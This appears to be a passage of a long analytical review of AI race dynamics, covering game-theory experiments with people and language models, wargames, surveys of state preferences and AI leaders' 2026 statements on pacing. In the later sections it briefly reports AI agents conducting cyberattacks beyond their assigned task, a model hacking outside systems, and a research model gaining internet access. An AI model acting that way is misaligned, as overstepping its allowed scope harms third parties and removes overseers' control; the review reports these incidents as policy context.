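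In each round, both participants chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied companies split the prize. Companies also earned a few points every round.

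| One participant's payoff | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

At the end of the race, the winner could suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30 percent chance of losing everything. Losers faced no setback and were not harmed by the winner's. This differs greatly from most models of AI races, in which a disaster harms both sides.

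### One round and the whole race are different games

A single round of this game is a Deadlock. Each participant gets a higher payoff from choosing Unsafe, whatever the rival does, and both do better when both choose Unsafe (2 each) than when both choose Safe (1 each).

Over nine rounds, two participants who always choose Safe each expect 59 points, 50 from the prize and 9 from the rounds. Two who always choose Unsafe each expect 68 points, 50 from the prize and 18 from the rounds, but only if they escape the setback, so their expected payoff is 68 × (1 − risk). Mutual safety is therefore better once the maximum risk exceeds about 13 percent.

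A participant who always chooses Unsafe against a rival who always chooses Safe has an expected payoff of 121.6 × (1 − risk), and the rival has an expected payoff of 5.4. If we assume participants choose one option and keep to it, we can use these figures to identify the game each group was playing. For comparison, the table also includes a risk of 30 percent, which no group faced.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe alone | Safe alone | Both Unsafe | Game |
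|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 | Deadlock |
| 30% | 59 | 85.1 | 5.4 | 47.6 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 | Stag Hunt |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 | Stag Hunt |

The race is a Prisoner's Dilemma at risks from about 13 to 51 percent, so the experiment did not test the game people most often use to describe AI races. The two Stag Hunts also require very different levels of trust, 68 percent when the maximum risk is 60 percent but only 3 percent when it is 90 percent.

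But participants could change their choice every round, which undermines the Stag Hunt. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 percent and one participant always chooses Safe. A rival who chooses Unsafe once in nine rounds finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize, with only a 10 percent chance of a setback. This strategy is worth about 99 points, compared with 59 for always choosing Safe. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the option to race with most precautions in place similarly undermined the mutual pause. Here, the other participant can see the Unsafe choice and respond to it, which protects mutual safety. When Fernández Domingos and Han compare four simple strategies, always choosing Safe is never an equilibrium. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, the only equilibrium is to start with Safe and then copy the rival's last choice.

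### What people did

From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64.0 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 55.8 percent when it was 60, and 56.4 percent when it was 90. The result did not support the researchers' preregistered prediction that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60. The trust required in the two-plan game fell from 68 to 3 percent between those two groups, with no visible effect on behaviour.

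The researchers added the 10 percent group later, after seeing the first results. Its higher rate of unsafe play may reflect the lower risk, but the groups also differed in other ways. South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group and 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The differences between the groups are no longer statistically significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

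The rival's last choice better predicted what a participant would do. In one analysis, a rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 2.3, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to 70. A more detailed analysis, which estimated the effect on participants who had themselves just chosen Safe, gave a factor of 1.8. Also allowing for each pair's general level of unsafe play reduced the factor to 1.3, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect differences between aggressive and cautious pairs, although copying could also have made some pairs aggressive.

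The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both participants had just chosen Safe, each further step a participant was behind was associated with about 1.3 times the odds of choosing Unsafe. This result is barely significant, and it is not significant in a version of the analysis that leaves out the participant's first-round choice. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point the other way, with those who were ahead more likely to choose it again. This could be a selection effect, because people inclined to choose Unsafe move ahead by doing so, which would hide some of any tendency to take risks when behind. But Fernández Domingos and Han did not assign anyone to lead or trail, and they describe these results as exploratory associations, so the word "drives" in the title is too strong.

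Participants' general appetite for risk did not predict how often they played Unsafe. It was measured before the race by having each participant choose one of six gambles, which ranged from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure as well as individual risk. They may be right, but the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe play came from competition, because every participant had a rival and the same incentive to beat them. Measuring that would require a comparison group that developed alone or for a smaller prize.

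The participants' behavior casts doubt on models whose players respond precisely to payoffs. In the researchers' own model, players copy more successful strategies. With strong imitation, it predicts almost universal unsafe play at 10 and 60 percent and almost none at 90. To match the participants, the researchers had to make imitation so weak that a player copies someone earning 50 points more only 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if payoffs made no difference. A model this random can fit moderate rates of unsafe play even if people don't use its four strategies.

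The stakes may also have been too small for participants to calculate carefully. Choosing Unsafe in one round earned an extra 1.4 points, worth less than 3p, and the whole prize was £2. A government with years to prepare and its security at risk might calculate more carefully, though it would have to estimate its payoffs, while the participants were shown theirs on a screen.

### Language models in the same race

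*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) reports results from the same game played by large language models. Fernández Domingos and Han were among its co-authors. Each of seven models played against copies of itself at the three levels of risk, which gave 60 records of play per model to compare with those of the 340 people.

Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano chose it 17 percent of the time, and its GPT-5.4 nano 54 percent. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 22 percent of the time, and Claude Opus 5 chose it 33 percent. Three of Google's Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. The next table gives rates over whole races for the five models that the paper breaks down by risk. The figures for people leave out the first round.

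| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

The Gemini models became safer as the risk rose, while the two GPT models, like people, showed no steady response. Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply, choosing Unsafe almost every time at 10 percent risk and almost never at 90 percent. Its overall Unsafe rate was 33 percent, so it must have rarely chosen Unsafe at 60 percent either. Two players who had to make the same choice and wanted the highest payoff would choose Unsafe at 10 percent, where mutual Unsafe has a slightly higher payoff than mutual Safe, and Safe at the higher levels, where mutual Unsafe has a much lower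 one. Opus may not have reasoned this way, but its choices were closer to this pattern than people's were.

Players who choose Unsafe about equally often can also behave differently. GPT-5.4 nano's rate of Unsafe choices was within two percentage points of people's. But when Pham and colleagues trained software to predict each player's next choice, the rival's last choice accounted for 48 percent of the predictive weight for people and 7 percent for GPT-5.4 nano. For Claude Sonnet 5 it was 51 percent, although Sonnet chose Unsafe less than half as often as people.

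People also played in more varied ways than the models did, which is the difference the paper's title refers to. Software that grouped similar records found eleven patterns of play, and all eleven occurred among people. Three patterns covered 95 percent of GPT-5 nano's records, and two covered all of Opus 5's. This narrower range is a good reason not to fill a simulated world with copies of one model and treat them as a population. It is less surprising as a fact about AI, because sixty records from one model are more like one person playing sixty times than like sixty people.

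In some cases, instructions changed the models' behavior more than the game did. In separate races, the researchers added a sentence describing the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. Switching from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. For GPT-5.4 nano the rise was 98 points, whereas raising the actual maximum risk from 10 to 90 percent lowered its unsafe play by one point. A model used to simulate a government is therefore likely to show the attitude to risk that the user described in the prompt.

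Pham and colleagues also checked whether a model could follow the game. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. Its choices might look strategic even when it had lost track of the score. This model was not one of the seven, and the paper offers no comparable evidence on whether the others understood the game.

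In races with three to five companies, GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe between 16 and 27 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4 nano chose it between 84 and 87 percent of the time. Neither rate rose steadily with the number of companies. Larger races also had different payoffs and longer instructions, so these figures don't isolate the effect of adding a company.

### Same game, different words

If a payoff matrix contains everything that matters to a player, rewording the game should not change what the player does. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 15 language models and 1,535 scenarios. GPT-5.1, one of the models tested, wrote the scenarios from a catalogue of AI risks and gave each the structure of one of six simple games. In one of the 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state faces the same choice.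 Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limit.

When the models saw only the stories, both copies cooperated in an average of 47 percent of the Prisoner's Dilemmas, from 2 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. Cobben and colleagues then added the numerical payoffs to the stories. Across the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, this raised the share of equilibrium play by 7.7 percentage points and reduced the share of choices that were best for both players together by 10.6 points. When they removed the stories and left only the payoffs, the models chose the equilibrium about 91 percent of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemmas.

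Adding the numbers made several models, including the GPT-5 family, less cooperative. Their rate of jointly best choices fell by 15 to 30 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and two others hardly changed.

The payoffs were the same only from the researchers' point of view, so the AI models weren't necessarily inconsistent. A story about autonomous weapons mentions accidental escalation and moral harm. An AI model might give these more weight than they have in the hidden payoffs, or take into account harm to civilians, who have no payoff in the game. If so, it was playing a different game from the one in the matrix. Government officials, who never see the modeller's numbers, could also be playing a different game. A race model can therefore have a correct equilibrium and still predict badly because it leaves out something that the real situation would bring to mind.

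Changing the order of the options is a cleaner test, since it adds no information about the consequences. In games where two players only had to pick the same option, the models succeeded 85 percent of the time. Randomly reordering the options reduced this by 10.5 points, because some of their apparent coordination came from picking whatever was listed first.

Cobben and colleagues also tested ways to improve outcomes with six models. Telling players that a trusted mediator had recommended a choice to each of them raised the share of jointly best outcomes by 31 percentage points. In Chicken, however, messages between the players raised the share of mutual crashes from 6 to 26 percent, and binding contracts raised it to 38 percent. When a model learned that its rival would swerve, it often drove straight on. The payoffs alone predict this danger of reassuring a rival in Chicken. The contracts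 and messages were only extra text in the prompt, so the result shows how models respond to being told about an agreement, not how well a real agreement would hold.

### Exercises without a payoff matrix

Role-playing exercises don't have to tell players what each outcome is worth. *Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game about the development of AI powerful enough to change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players, though five at conferences had 20 to 60. Four teams represented two states and two technology companies, usually from the United States and China. In each turn, the teams chose policies in their own words and divided their research effort among projects, in secret if they wished.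 A facilitator then decided what happened, sometimes by rolling dice.

Companies almost always raced when all research was public. In most games, teams secretly did things they condemned in public, and companies that had lectured governments about safety often neglected it until the end. Agreements to slow down, or to develop the most powerful systems jointly, were rare, and at least one important team usually broke them. No team ever delayed deploying such a system because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game.

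The last finding is striking because so many of the players knew about the danger. In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. But players who take the part of a technology company are asked to do what such a company would do, so the result may show that informed people *expect* companies to deploy regardless, not that companies will. Sessions also averaged only about four and a half hours, so a team that delayed might never find out how its story ended.

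The broken agreements are weaker evidence of bad faith than they seem. The facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply or try to cheat, which suggested cheating to all of them. Even if four teams each independently had an 80 percent chance of complying, at least one would cheat 59 percent of the time.

The rules of *Intelligence Rising* also shaped the players' incentives. The game had no payoff matrix, but its conditions for winning included accumulating military, cyber or political power. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they designed it so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted first, and they observed that governments usually acted too late. This may be a realistic warning, but it is partly a result of the rules, much as an equilibrium is a result of the payoffs.

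The same three people helped to design the game, ran the sessions and drew the lessons from them, and they acknowledge that this could introduce bias. They had written records for 17 of the 43 games, and they report most patterns as happening "often" or "in quite a few games", without counts. They observed that players representing China took safety at least as seriously as those representing the United States. Almost all the games with a known location took place in Britain, other European countries or the United States, so this is better evidence of how people there imagine the Chinese government than of the government itself.

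The games are more useful for finding options that a modeller has left out. In quite a few of them, the losing side attacked to stop the leader. Teams stole one another's research, states took over companies, and several teams often reached the most powerful systems in the same turn. A payoff table with one winner and two options, racing and restraint, leaves all of this out. Even without knowing how often these things happen, a modeller can ask whether adding them would change the result.

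RAND's *Day After AGI* exercises are shorter and more uniform. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes two-hour sessions for 10 to 16 people, who usually play members of the US National Security Council, with a facilitator as the National Security Advisor. The players respond to a crisis, learn how it has developed, respond again, and recommend a course of action to the president. By October 2025, according to Girven, a member of the team, RAND had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios. These took more than 1,400 player hours, or about 700 seats at two hours each.

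The scenario closest to an AI race is *Two Moonshots*. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe it in their *Infinite Potential* report, drawing on six sessions. Players learn that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. They then hear that an American company claims to have reached it already and wants government support.

Players given the same facts disagreed about what to do. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or hold back China's. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Players who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

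These disagreements correspond closely to two quantities in the matrix that Abraham and colleagues, also at RAND, use: the difference between finishing first and second, and the shared cost of rushing. The exercises therefore support that model's choice of quantities but don't supply values for them. The players wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting advantage, because they couldn't judge this from the information they had.

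Smith and colleagues found a different uncertainty in four sessions about a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. Players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI that had escaped control. The race models assume that a player at least knows who its opponent is. In a real crisis, a government might retaliate against a rival for an attack that neither of them carried out.

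*Day After AGI* can't show how a race between two governments would unfold, because only the American side has players and China's scripted plan doesn't respond to what they do. The players also discuss options prepared by their fictional staff, so the designers influence which options get attention. Comparing sessions that differed only in, say, the size of China's programme could show whether its size changes the players' recommendations, but all six *Two Moonshots* sessions used the same scenario. Girven describes the purpose of the exercises as "not prediction but preparedness", and they are better suited to preparedness.

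RAND has partly addressed a separate problem, which is that players may not resemble real decision makers. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026), a report on a hypothetical pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus, draws on ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior government officials. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing members of a cabinet. Unlike students and online volunteers, officials know how their governments work and what their ministers would refuse to consider. But these exercises dealt with accidents and misuse rather than a race against a rival. Officials in such sessions also play people more senior than themselves, and can recommend giving up a lead without having to defend the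 decision to voters, generals or investors.

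## Whether states and firms hold the assumed preferences

Asking decision makers what they want is a more direct way to find out. In the 1980s, most game theorists who modelled the nuclear arms race used a Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1985), the psychologist Scott Plous checked that choice against what people in politics said they preferred, using a survey of the US Senate, a survey of people standing in for Soviet political elites, and a review of both countries' public declarations. He concluded that the two sides were probably in a different situation, which he called a perceptual dilemma.

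*The Nuclear Arms Race* (Plous, 1993) defines a perceptual dilemma as one in which each side likes mutual arms reductions best and wants above all to avoid disarming alone, but believes that the other side would most like to arm alone. The first two conditions describe a player in a Stag Hunt. The third is a mistaken belief about the rival, which can keep a race going by itself. In the Stag Hunt table at the start, restraint was worthwhile only if the rival was at least two-thirds likely to hold back. A government that thinks its rival is in a Prisoner's Dilemma expects the rival to race whatever happens, so it races too. The rival reasons the same way, and each side sees the other race, as it feared.

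The surveys are suggestive evidence for this. A senator who says that America wants mutual disarmament and Moscow wants superiority may believe it, or may be giving the answer that makes American missiles look defensive. In place of Soviet respondents, Plous asked members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset, for the 1993 article, to estimate what American and Soviet leaders preferred. They had less reason to flatter either superpower, but they were guessing at other governments' preferences. Another Australian survey, of federal parliamentarians, a chamber of commerce, and army and peace groups, found that respondents saw a Prisoner's Dilemma more often than a perceptual dilemma.

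Plous also thought the game had changed. He accepted that American and Soviet preferences had resembled a Prisoner's Dilemma for much of the Cold War, so a model that was accurate in 1960 could have been out of date by 1990.

Surveying each side about what it wants and what it thinks the other wants can still miss the cause of a race. O'Neill describes a model of why the superpowers built far more nuclear weapons than deterrence required. Each government knows that superiority is militarily useless, and knows that its adversary understands this too. But neither is sure that the adversary sees it as understanding this, and that doubt is enough to make both build weapons they know are useless. A survey would also have to cover what each government thinks the other believes about it.

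### Which remedy works depends on the game

If Plous was right, opening with cooperation might end the race, though it would be naive in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Plous (1987), in an article also called *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, tested this in an experiment. Some participants played a Prisoner's Dilemma and others a perceptual dilemma. They faced a strategy that either matched their moves from the start or cooperated unconditionally for a while and then matched them. Matching from the start kept participants competitive in both games. Opening with cooperation produced significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma than in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

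The payoffs in the Stag Hunt table show why such an opening can be worth trying. Suppose both governments have been racing, which earns each 18 points a round. One then holds back for two rounds, and the other decides in the second whether to follow. If it doesn't, the first government loses 16 points compared with racing, because holding back alone earns 10 a round. If it does, each government earns 54 points a round from then on. With ten more rounds after those two, the attempt is worthwhile if the rival is more than 4 percent likely to follow. With only one more round, the threshold is 20 percent. Both are far below the two-thirds required in a single round.

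This arithmetic holds only if a government can make up for a lost round. In an AI race where a small lead grows by itself, a government might lose much more than 16 points through two rounds of restraint.

In *Arms Races and Cooperation*, Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985) focused on how states' preferences affect how well different ways of slowing an arms race work. They compared acting alone, bargaining through actions, and formal negotiation under different preferences and kinds of uncertainty. The sources of uncertainty were rivals who misrepresent themselves, poor intelligence, difficulty interpreting a rival's actions, and problems of control. Their examples came from nineteenth- and twentieth-century arms races that did not end in war.

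One of their footnotes shows how hard it can be to predict the effect of even a simple unilateral step. Suppose a country builds defences that make each of its rival's weapons 10 percent less effective. The rival needs more weapons for any given objective, but this makes each objective more expensive, so it may aim for less. It will build roughly 5 percent more weapons if its demand responds weakly to the higher cost, and roughly 5 percent fewer if its demand responds strongly. The defender can't tell which will happen without knowing how much the rival wants those objectives.

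### What racing reveals

Surveys are unreliable, and conduct in an arms race also reveals little about preferences. Downs and Rocke (1987) explain why in a footnote to *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*. A race requires only that each side would rather race against a racing rival than hold back alone. Many games meet that condition, and the two sides may be playing different ones.

The next table applies this to the five games, assuming that a player always prefers its rival to hold back.

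| Game | Best reply if the rival races | Best reply if the rival holds back | Prefers mutual restraint or mutual racing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | race | race | restraint |
| Deadlock | race | race | racing |
| Stag Hunt | race | hold back | restraint |
| Chicken | hold back | race | restraint |
| Harmony | hold back | hold back | restraint |

During a race, an observer sees only how each player responds when its rival races. The fact that both race rules out Harmony and, if the players understand each other, Chicken. Downs and colleagues similarly exclude Chicken from their analysis because two players in Chicken would not keep racing for years. But they add that some of the games they exclude can produce arms races when information is imperfect. Two players in Chicken might both race for some time, each expecting the other to give way.

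A sincere statement that everyone should slow down would rule out Deadlock as well. That leaves the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, which require different policies. They differ only in what a player would do if its rival held back, and nobody can observe that while the rival is racing.

Downs and Rocke's simulations illustrate the same difficulty. A simulated rival might continue its build-up whatever happens, match the other side's last move, or match it cautiously by answering a concession with a smaller one. In a steady race, all three types add the same quantity of arms every turn, so a state can learn which type it faces only by changing its own build-up.

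Downs and Rocke quote Garwin's 1985 proposal for such a test. The United States would temporarily cut its nuclear forces by half, sending half its missile submarines to the Antarctic, piling 20 metres of earth over half its Minuteman silos and putting half its bombers in storage. It would then invite the Soviet Union to do the same within six weeks, and make the cuts permanent if it did. A Soviet refusal would not have proved that Moscow had Deadlock preferences, because it might have suspected a trick. Acceptance would have been stronger evidence, because it would have required a real sacrifice.

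### American and Chinese aims

American leaders often talk about winning the AI race. The White House's July 2025 AI plan is titled *Winning the Race*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects further examples. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in August 2026 that it is important to accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals. President Trump has declared that whoever wins AI wins, and that America will keep leading China and everyone else.

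These remarks suggest that the speakers value first place highly, but give little evidence of how they rank the other outcomes. A player would want to win in a Prisoner's Dilemma, in Deadlock, or, if sure that China was racing, in a Stag Hunt. Rendall and colleagues also quote the Trump administration's aim of dismantling "unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning. That fits Deadlock somewhat better, because it suggests the administration thinks a slower race would avoid little danger. But a government could remove rules it considered useless and still want an agreement on the most dangerous systems.

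The speakers also have different interests. A congressional commission can recommend a crash programme without having to pay for it, and a company's chief executive benefits if the government treats the company's competitors as a national threat. O'Neill mentions a model of the Cold War whose six players were the government, electorate and military-industrial complex of each superpower. The two military-industrial complexes could not openly collude, but they could still advance their common goals. A similar model of AI would treat the White House and the laboratories as separate players, and evidence of what one wanted would not establish what the other wanted.

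Rendall and colleagues judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Official Chinese policy partly supports this view. The State Council's "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025 concentrate on spreading AI through the economy, and set targets of over 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and over 90 percent by 2030. A government whose first priority was superintelligence would probably have set a different kind of target. *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a chapter by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that Rendall and colleagues cite, compares the rhetoric of an AI race with the reality.

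There is also evidence that China may want to race. In 2017 China's State Council set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The Chinese company DeepSeek says its aim is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive said in 2025 that the company was working towards superintelligence. Chinese laboratories build the best openly available models, which are only months behind the leading American ones. Spreading AI through an economy also pays for chips, engineers and data centres that a government could later use in a race. A laggard that wanted to race would also have good reason to keep quiet, because announcing it might make the leader speed up or tighten its export controls.

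China's conduct so far has at least three explanations, and each implies something different about the future.

- **Its leaders may not believe in superintelligence.** Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers in general to dismiss the idea as science fiction until they see concrete evidence. Restraint would then cost China nothing, but it could end as soon as its leaders changed their minds. A successful American crash programme would be just the sort of evidence to change them.
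- **They may want to race but lack the chips.** In that case the apparent restraint would disappear once supply improved.
- **They may believe in the danger and prefer that nobody races.** Only this explanation makes China a promising partner for an agreement without any change in its beliefs.

Correcting a government's false belief about a rival ends a race only if that government would rather match the rival's restraint than exploit it. Suppose American analysts convince the White House that China is 75 percent likely to hold back, when it had previously thought 40 percent. With the Stag Hunt payoffs from the first section, the United States should now hold back, because the new estimate is above the 67 percent threshold. With the Prisoner's Dilemma or Chicken payoffs, it should race at either estimate, and in Chicken the higher estimate makes racing more attractive.

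Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States put safety first and avoid provoking a race. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung had already argued against racing in their 2025 paper, so the two works are not independent assessments. Some of the advice from Rendall and colleagues would be worthwhile in several games. Research that makes American AI safer lowers the danger whatever China wants. The value of avoiding provocation depends much more on whether and why China is holding back.

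### What the heads of AI companies say

Statements by company leaders seem to fit a Stag Hunt more clearly. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would too. As *Racing to Ruin* reports, Hassabis replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that and that it would be better for the world, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* takes these statements to suggest that each firm would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do the same.

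Neither answer shows whether the firms are in a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt. Amodei preferred everyone pausing to everyone racing, but so does a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The question to Hassabis came closer to distinguishing the two games, because it included the assumption that everyone else would stop. But it was about whether he would *advocate* a pause, which is easier than keeping to one when a competitor's absence has made the race easier to win. Amodei's remark about enforcement doesn't settle the matter either, because people use "enforceable" for what firms need in both games. In a Stag Hunt, they need to see that their rivals have stopped, while in a Prisoner's Dilemma they also need a penalty for starting again.

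In September, Amodei (2026) went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable so that work on preventing harm can keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to help build its successors and that in July a group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task, in what became known as the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. He thought even an extra year or two, if companies used it well, could greatly reduce the danger.

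The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes Amodei's plan. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators permanent access like its own employees'. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei noted that some coordination between companies is legally difficult and would need government support.

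Other AI leaders welcomed Amodei's call for a slower race. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that pacing was needed and said it had been a main topic at the company for weeks, and Elon Musk of xAI said that Amodei was right. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* quotes Hassabis as saying that the essay pointed to the right path, although the details needed work.

If all four meant what they said, none of their companies is in Deadlock. But agreeing on the goal did not oblige any of them to slow down. According to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026), the only step Anthropic committed to taking alone was the first, letting in evaluators. A firm in a Stag Hunt that did not yet trust its rivals might do this because evaluators would help the companies check one another. A firm in a Prisoner's Dilemma might do it too, because it could let evaluators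 in without slowing down.

The response to that commitment is the closest thing in 2026 to the tests that Plous and Garwin had in mind. Anthropic acted unilaterally, and on the same day Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. This suggests that OpenAI is willing to match a rival. But Anthropic gave up little compared with what slowing down would require, so the promise doesn't show whether OpenAI would match a larger sacrifice.

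The plan also treats China differently from American competitors. Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The Chinese government could see this as a demand that China stay permanently in second place. In the matrices, mutual restraint between equals gives each an even chance at the prize, but restraint is worth much less to a country that must stay behind. Even if Amodei sincerely wants a Stag Hunt among American companies, his terms could leave China preferring to race.

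### Motives that produce the same words

A company could support pacing for reasons that the matrices leave out. Limits on speed tend to preserve the existing ranking, which helps the leader. Safety rules can cost a small competitor more than a large one. A reputation for caution can attract customers and staff, and warning about a product's dangers also advertises its power. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's earlier advocacy brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, meaning an attempt to shape rules in its own favour. He wrote while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. That could cast doubt on his motives, or it could make his call for pacing more credible, because many investors would rather hear that growth will be fast.

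Anthropic also faced outside pressure. Anderson Morris reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow down development* that growing numbers of American lawmakers wanted new rules for AI. An Anthropic researcher had resigned that week, warning about the danger, and the company had just revealed another case in which one of its models hacked outside systems. A chief executive who cared only about profit might have judged this a good time to call for caution.

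A rough calculation shows how much a public statement can change an observer's view of a company's preferences. An analyst might start by considering a company equally likely to be in a Stag Hunt, a Prisoner's Dilemma or Deadlock. The analyst thinks its leader would publicly support a joint slowdown with a probability of 90 percent in a Stag Hunt, 70 percent in a Prisoner's Dilemma and 40 percent in Deadlock. The last two figures are high because a company that intends to race gains if its rivals hold back. After hearing such a statement, the analyst should put the probabilities of the three games at 45, 35 and 20 percent. Deadlock is now less likely, but the analyst still has little basis for choosing between assurance and enforcement. Seeing the company race would not change these probabilities, because a company that expects its rivals to race would do so in all three games.

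Preferences can also change from one statement to the next. Musk signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause and founded xAI the same year. This is consistent with hypocrisy, but also with the behavior of a Stag Hunt player who has concluded that nobody else will stop. Amodei and Altman did not sign. Amodei says he didn't because the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. If that is his real reason, his values may have stayed the same while his estimate of the danger rose, which alone can change which game he is playing.

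### OpenAI's pauses

Actions that require a sacrifice should be better evidence of preferences than words. In August 2026, OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model, for just over two weeks before releasing it to a limited group of users. In mid-September, its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold while the company put new safeguards in place. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a second pause, from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Reuters reported in late September that the company had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due out in October and had fallen short in tests of alignment, or how reliably a model does what its developers intend.

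A company could race as hard as it dared and still stop occasionally for repairs. A brief pause while rivals continue therefore doesn't show that a company has the preferences of a player in Chicken or Harmony, the only games in which a player would choose to hold back alone. In the matrices, restraint means a slower pace throughout the race, whereas the two pauses together lasted less than four weeks. OpenAI then resumed training and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

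A company might shelve a model without considering its rivals. Suppose that releasing a flawed model would earn the company 10 points but carry a 20 percent chance of an incident that costs it 60 in lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation. The expected loss is 12 points, so the company should shelve the model even if it cares nothing about harm to anyone else. If an incident would cost it only 40 points, the expected loss is 8 and it should release the model. Neither decision is evidence of whether the company would accept a slower race if its competitors did. After the July cyberattacks, OpenAI had good reason to expect that another incident would be expensive.

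The pauses are evidence against the crudest model of a race, in which a company gives up any amount of safety for any amount of speed. They show that a leading developer will accept a delay of weeks when it thinks its own systems are unsafe. They would be better evidence of its preferences towards rivals if OpenAI had offered to extend a pause on condition that others joined, or had continued one after fixing the immediate problem. Putting the large training run on hold is closer to such evidence, because it could be a bigger sacrifice than a short pause, but outsiders don't know when the run would otherwise have begun.

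### What outsiders can see

An observer has to know what a company is doing before interpreting its conduct. In November 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of how fast AI research was advancing at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

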